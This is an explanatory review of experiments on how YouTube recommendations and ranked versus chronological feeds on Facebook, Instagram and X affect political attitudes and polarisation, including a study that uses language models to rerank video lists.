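YouTube's recommendations could still depend substantially on what people watch despite the 0.02, because one day's viewing is a small part of a long record. Participants had been watching about 0.4 news videos per active day. The extension could add six an hour, which was enough to double the share of news in their recommendations.

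The records also show that participants were selective about which recommended videos they watched, unlike the bots. In the first week, the political videos recommended to conservative participants had an average slant of 0.25, on the same −1 to +1 scale, but the ones they watched averaged 0.56. For very conservative participants, the figures were 0.35 and 0.59. Both recommendations and viewing became less one-sided during the intervention, so people's choices depended partly on what was recommended and partly on what they were looking for.

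A survey at the end of the third week covered political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarisation and support for democratic norms. Watching more news had no detectable effect on any of them. This is a weak test of the filter bubble claim, because the extra videos were balanced news from mainstream outlets and two weeks is short. The analysis also related people's answers to how much news they had watched, which was partly their own choice, instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups.

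### Half a video's difference

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether recommendations change political attitudes. They built a site that looks like YouTube and used it to run four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. The first experiment was about gun control, and the other three were about the minimum wage.

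In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five in total. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. The recommendations came from YouTube's own suggestions for each video, but the researchers changed the mix. A balanced list had two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted list had three on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other. Liberals and conservatives began with a video they were likely to agree with, and moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side.

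The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they reduced the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12 percentage points and increased the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 points. Both groups also chose their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, whichever lists they saw. That preference is mild, perhaps because people could only partly guess a video's position from its thumbnail and title.

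The researchers measured attitudes a week before and immediately after the session, on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most comparisons between slanted and balanced lists showed no detectable difference. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. Trust in the media and hostility towards the other party showed no consistent change.

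These experiments were large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question in the index.

The slanted lists were a weaker treatment than they sound. Each list's slant depended on the last video watched, not on the viewer, so a single choice from the other side reversed the slant of the next list. If someone picks at random, the four choices have a 75%, 63%, 56% and 53% chance of matching the opening video's side. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for balanced lists, which amounts to a difference of half a video over four choices. The observed difference was about half a video for conservatives and a quarter of a video for liberals.

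The results for moderates suggest that the size of this difference mattered. Moderates began with either a conservative or a liberal video. With slanted lists, the two groups' first videos differed and, if they chose at random, so did about one of the next four. Those who began with the conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with the liberal one. With balanced lists, only the first video differed, and the groups' attitudes showed no detectable difference. So the videos probably persuaded people a little, but the choice between slanted and balanced lists changed too little of what they watched for the effect to be detectable.

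The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole claim by assigning participants a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Increasing extremity made no detectable difference to anyone's attitudes, though moderates did respond to which side the videos took. Liu and colleagues had to construct the escalating sequences themselves because, in the recommendations they collected from YouTube, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

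### Twenty-three minutes and years of use

The average session lasted 23 minutes, and critics can object that we learn little from it about years of use. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out long-term effects, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They defend the session length by noting that the median exposure was 101 seconds in a decade of persuasion experiments published in the same journal, and that one study detected changes in views on immigration and welfare after videos averaging 52 seconds.

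This defence works well against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly convert people, but less well against the idea that they shift attitudes slowly. A one-minute video can have a measurable effect if it is the only difference between two groups, but here both groups watched 23 minutes of fairly similar videos.

Under the affinity-driven update, a slow process would produce little change in one session. Suppose each video moves Ana with a step size of 0.01 and she starts 80° from the position it favours. After five videos she is 79.5° away and her affinity has risen from 0.17 to 0.18, a change no experiment of this size could detect. After 500 videos she is about 2° away. The null result counts strongly against step sizes like the 0.5 used in earlier examples, at least for these two political issues, but it can't distinguish a step size of 0.01 from zero. It also can't show whether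 small effects add up, as they do in the model, or fade before the next session.

A longer experiment suggests that some effects last. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months. The strongest encouragement was a quiz every two weeks that paid $20 for correct answers. People in the quiz groups watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Around the 2024 election, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who had followed non-political creators. They were still giving more to liberal causes the following January.

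Part of that gap arose because the comparison group moved to the right. The researchers attribute this shift to the quizzes, which raised everyone's use of social media by 10% at a time when right-leaning content was doing well. The progressive creators also seemed to have larger effects on people who disagreed with them, which is further evidence against repulsion.

The study makes it harder to argue that online videos can't change political attitudes. But the researchers chose the creators and paid people to watch, and the political lean of participants' wider feeds didn't change noticeably. The study therefore shows how months of watching different videos can affect people, but it doesn't show whether a recommender would suggest those videos.

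### When a language model orders the list

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used three language models to reorder the YouTube sidebar lists that the counterfactual bots had collected. The study used 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 people. Each model received summaries of the last ten videos watched and of 30 candidate videos. Nobody watched anything from the new lists, so the study measures what people would be shown but not whether their tastes would change.

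One instruction was only to match the person's recent viewing closely. The other was also to include a wider range of topics and views, and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The scores in the table are for right-leaning sessions. Each is the probability that a video of the stated kind ranks above one that isn't, so 0.5 means that neither tends to rank higher.

| How the list is ordered | Video on the viewer's main topics | Conspiratorial or extreme video |
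|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Similarity of the text to past viewing | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Language models, matching only | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Language models, with the extra instructions | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.43 |

With the simple instruction, the models also moved politically agreeable videos up the list. Those videos scored 0.50 in YouTube's order and between 0.59 and 0.71 in the models' order. Plain text similarity had much the same effect without a language model. A system that matches the topics and wording of what someone has watched will tend to match its politics too.

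YouTube's scores near 0.5 measure only the order of the 30 candidates, which YouTube had already selected with the person's history on record. A list of 30 videos could lean heavily to the right and still score 0.5, so these scores don't mean that the sidebar is politically neutral.

The extra instructions moved conspiratorial and extreme videos well down the list with all three models. They also eliminated much of the improvement in relevance, but the lists still matched the viewer's topics slightly better than YouTube's order did. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the labels are rough. Human reviewers, who often disagreed with one another at first, found that about 38% of the videos the classifier marked as conspiratorial or extreme were neither.

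The three models also behaved differently under the same simple instruction. Two ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos higher than chance would, while the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked them at about chance level. When the researchers explicitly asked for partisan content in a separate test, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. A platform that replaced one language model with another could therefore change what its users see, even if it kept the same instructions.

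## X and Facebook: switching the ranked feed on and off

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first instead of using the algorithm's ranking, but keeps the accounts a user chose to follow. Researchers have used this difference in two large experiments on political attitudes. One found no effect from switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram. The other, on X, found an effect only from switching the ranking on.

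### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by academics and Meta employees that gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US presidential election. In August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of American adults' feeds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Volunteers agreed to complete five surveys and share data on their activity. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group had the chronological feed and the rest kept the ranked one.

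In a companion experiment on Facebook, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation took part (193,880 participants), and they were heavy users. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut participants' time on Facebook by about a fifth. They spent some of the saved time on TikTok and YouTube instead, where other algorithms choose the content.

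The chronological feed also changed what people saw.

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. More of the feed came from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

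None of this had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over policy, political knowledge or the study's other main attitude measures. In another companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut like-minded content by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

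### How much the Facebook result rules out

As Cunningham (2023) points out, "no effect" in this study means an effect on affective polarisation of less than about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured polarisation, on average, about six weeks after the feeds changed. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or just under 0.03 a year, so the experiment rules out a six-week effect larger than about one year's growth at that rate. This is good evidence against a fast effect, but the experiment could easily miss a slow one that builds up over years.

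On Facebook, the chronological feed also removed much of the uncivil content but added political posts and content from untrustworthy sources. If all three kinds of content make people more hostile to the other party, the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out.

Meta was also changing Facebook's ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. The control group therefore had less untrustworthy news in its feed than Facebook users normally get.

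Without that drop, the ranked feed would have contained about a third more untrustworthy content, and switching to the chronological feed would have increased it by about 28% instead of 69%. These estimates are rough because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and their dates only partly overlap, but they show that the experiment tested an unusual version of the ranked feed.

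### Switching X's ranked feed on

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", a chronological one. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

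At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups. The table shows their average results at the end.

| | Stayed on chronological (626 people) | Moved to ranked (580) | Stayed on ranked (1,918) | Moved to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
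| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, moving to the ranked one raised the priority given to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). The share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fell by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0).

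All three intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. An index combining every question on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). This is firmer evidence because the index doesn't depend on which questions the researchers highlight.

Partisanship and affective polarisation didn't change, with an estimated effect very close to zero. The X and Facebook experiments therefore had the same result on affective polarisation. A population can shift in one direction without its two sides moving apart, so a study that measures only polarisation can miss a change of opinion.

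Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The overall index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, calculated from the published p-value. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the change would have been about −0.12, far outside that interval. This group was also three times as large as the group moved the other way, so a lack of precision can't explain the missing effect.

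The table also shows this asymmetry. The three groups that had used the ranked feed, before or during the experiment, ended up with similar views, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed had different views. A lasting effect that appears within seven weeks would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because people had chosen their original feeds.

### The accounts that remain

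To see what the ranking promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. News organisations' share of posts was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked feed, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

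Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The ranked feed therefore leaned right only in comparison with the chronological feed. It still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

The ranked feed also led people to follow new accounts. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their usernames, those who moved to the ranked feed followed more conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological one, by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31). The difference for conservative activists was 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32). There was no detectable difference for liberal accounts or news outlets. Moving off the ranked feed did not detectably change the mix of accounts people followed.

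A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows, so following these new accounts changes what it shows. Gauthier and colleagues compared what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the experiment. For people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, posts by conservative accounts made up 9.0 percentage points more of the chronological feed (2.6 to 15.5), a rise of 60%. They found no such difference before the experiment. This result is less certain than the survey findings because only 599 people across all four groups ran the extension at the end.

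Suppose 15 of every 100 posts in Ana's chronological feed come from conservative accounts. She tries the ranked feed, follows several activists it shows her, and then switches back. Although the algorithm no longer selects her posts, 24 of every 100 now come from conservative accounts because she still follows those activists.

### What a switch-off experiment can detect

Suppose that using the ranked feed shifts Ana's answer to some political question by 5 points. Of these, 4 come from the accounts she starts to follow and 1 comes from the way the algorithm orders today's posts. An experiment that introduces her to the ranked feed and gives her time to find those accounts would measure an effect of 5. An experiment that takes the ranked feed away years later would measure an effect of 1, because she would still follow those accounts. A researcher who had only the second result might conclude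 that ranking has little effect.

The effect could also persist in Ana's mind. If a post convinced her of something in 2021, a chronological feed in 2023 won't necessarily change her mind back. Preferences persist in the same way under the affinity-driven update.

A null result from switching off the ranked feed could therefore mean either that the ranking never changed anyone's views or that it changed them and the change lasted. It is evidence only against effects that need the ranking to continue. The 2020 experiment is thus weaker evidence about past effects, because its participants had already been using ranked feeds. The same limit applies to the random feeds on TipTop in India.

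To test why the change in views persists, researchers could move people off the ranked feed and restore the list of accounts they followed before they joined it. If their views moved back, the accounts they had followed while on the ranked feed were sustaining the change. If not, they had probably adopted the new views as their own.

Gauthier and colleagues mention indirect evidence on this explanation. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, and a 2018 experiment found that people who gave up Facebook for a month became less politically polarised. But Cunningham shows that this finding depends heavily on one question, which asked how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Neither of the experiment's two measures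 of affective polarisation changed significantly, so the experiment gives the explanation little support.

### How firm the X result is

The asymmetry might also come from differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

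Because the ranked feed is the default, many of the people who moved to it had probably used it before and opted out. If that earlier use had a lasting effect on them, the experiment would understate the effect of a first exposure.

The most important group, those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one, had only 580 people, so the 5.5-point difference on the Trump investigations amounts to about 32 people. The first survey covered partisanship and feelings about the parties, but only the final one covered policy and current events. The researchers could compare the groups' views on those topics at the end but couldn't measure how much each person's views had changed. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but adjusting for people's earlier answers would have made it more precise.

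Non-compliance and dropout seem to be smaller problems. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the browser extension recorded 89% compliance among those who installed it. People who used the wrong feed would tend to make the two groups more alike and the measured effects too small. About a fifth of participants dropped out, slightly more among those who had to change feeds (22.7% compared with 20.9%). The researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the estimates and concluded that it didn't explain them.

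The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Yet the share of conservative content among political posts rose more in Democrats' feeds (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than in Republicans' and independents' (from 52.4% to 54.2%). This fits biased assimilation and doesn't support repulsion, which would have made Democrats more liberal. However, the sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

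The results come from one platform in one summer, after Elon Musk bought it and a year before he endorsed Trump. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever content is engaging, which at that time happened to be more conservative. The same design could push opinion in another direction elsewhere. If it promoted both sides equally, people might move in opposite directions and the average might not change.

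Political posts also made up a larger share of the X feeds, about half compared with 13.5% on Facebook, although the two studies classified posts differently. A change in ranking can therefore affect more political content on X.

Both experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, so they measure only the effect of ranking beyond that of people's own choice of accounts. Neither shows how people's views would differ if their feeds had nothing to do with their tastes.

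### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) left X's algorithm running and changed the position of one kind of post. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users had a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The extension reordered each person's feed as it loaded, showing some participants more of these posts and others fewer.

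Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The two-point effect equals roughly three years of growth in the gap between Americans' feelings about their own party and the other one, which widened by about 25 points in 40 years, according to the figures Cunningham cites. The effect is also about three times as large as the smallest one the Facebook experiment could detect, so a less sensitive test alone doesn't explain the null result on Facebook. The more likely reasons are that a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once and that Facebook showed people much less political content.

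The reranking experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm increases hostility, because that depends on whether the algorithm promotes such posts. Some evidence suggests that it promoted them when X was still Twitter. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users rated their feelings after each post they read. Posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking left them with a worse view of the other side, and a better view of their own, than posts from a chronological feed did.

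Both studies measured short-term reactions, and ten days is too short to show whether such feelings fade, last or build up. Their results may also not apply to other platforms. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what held for Twitter four years earlier might not be relevant to X today.

### How ranking changes what people post

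All these experiments change what individual users see, but not the supply of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, posters learn which messages spread, and the content available to everyone gradually changes.

Suppose Ben posts about local politics. His calm posts get ten likes and his angry ones get a hundred, so he writes more angry ones. Ana follows him on a chronological feed and sees those angry posts even though no algorithm ranks her feed.

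An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds can't detect this effect, because both groups read posts by the same people. Suppose Ben and others like him have made all their readers 3 points more hostile to the other party, and a ranked feed adds 1 point for those who use it. The experiment would find a 1-point difference. If the platform stopped ranking everyone's feed and writers eventually returned to their old habits, hostility could fall by 4 points among people who had used the ranked feed and by 3 among the rest.

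Some researchers think platforms have most of their influence through the people who produce content. In a discussion of the Meta studies, Munger suggests that the effect of audience feedback on producers is by far the largest. In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, Törnberg (2026) writes that the large exposure studies "measured the wrong thing", because platforms change politics mainly by changing how politicians, journalists and movements compete for attention.

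The argument identifies a real gap in the experiments, but it doesn't show how large the missing effect is. Lin and colleagues' simulations, in which creators move towards the users who like their work, show only that such an effect is possible. Researchers could test for it directly by changing the ranking for whole communities that have little contact with one another. They could also change how widely a platform spreads certain posts by randomly chosen creators, then check whether those creators start to write differently.

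The Meta experiments were short, made a narrow change and left participants' friends and family on their usual feeds. Allowing for these limits, Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as the effects in the experiments. Cunningham therefore considers the results consistent with social media having caused all of the growth in American polarisation. That seems a little too strong, since 20 times the upper limit of 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6, or just over half of the total rise.

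Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause of rising polarisation in the United States, for reasons that don't depend on these experiments. Polarisation there had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan content. Other countries with the same platforms have not seen a similar rise.
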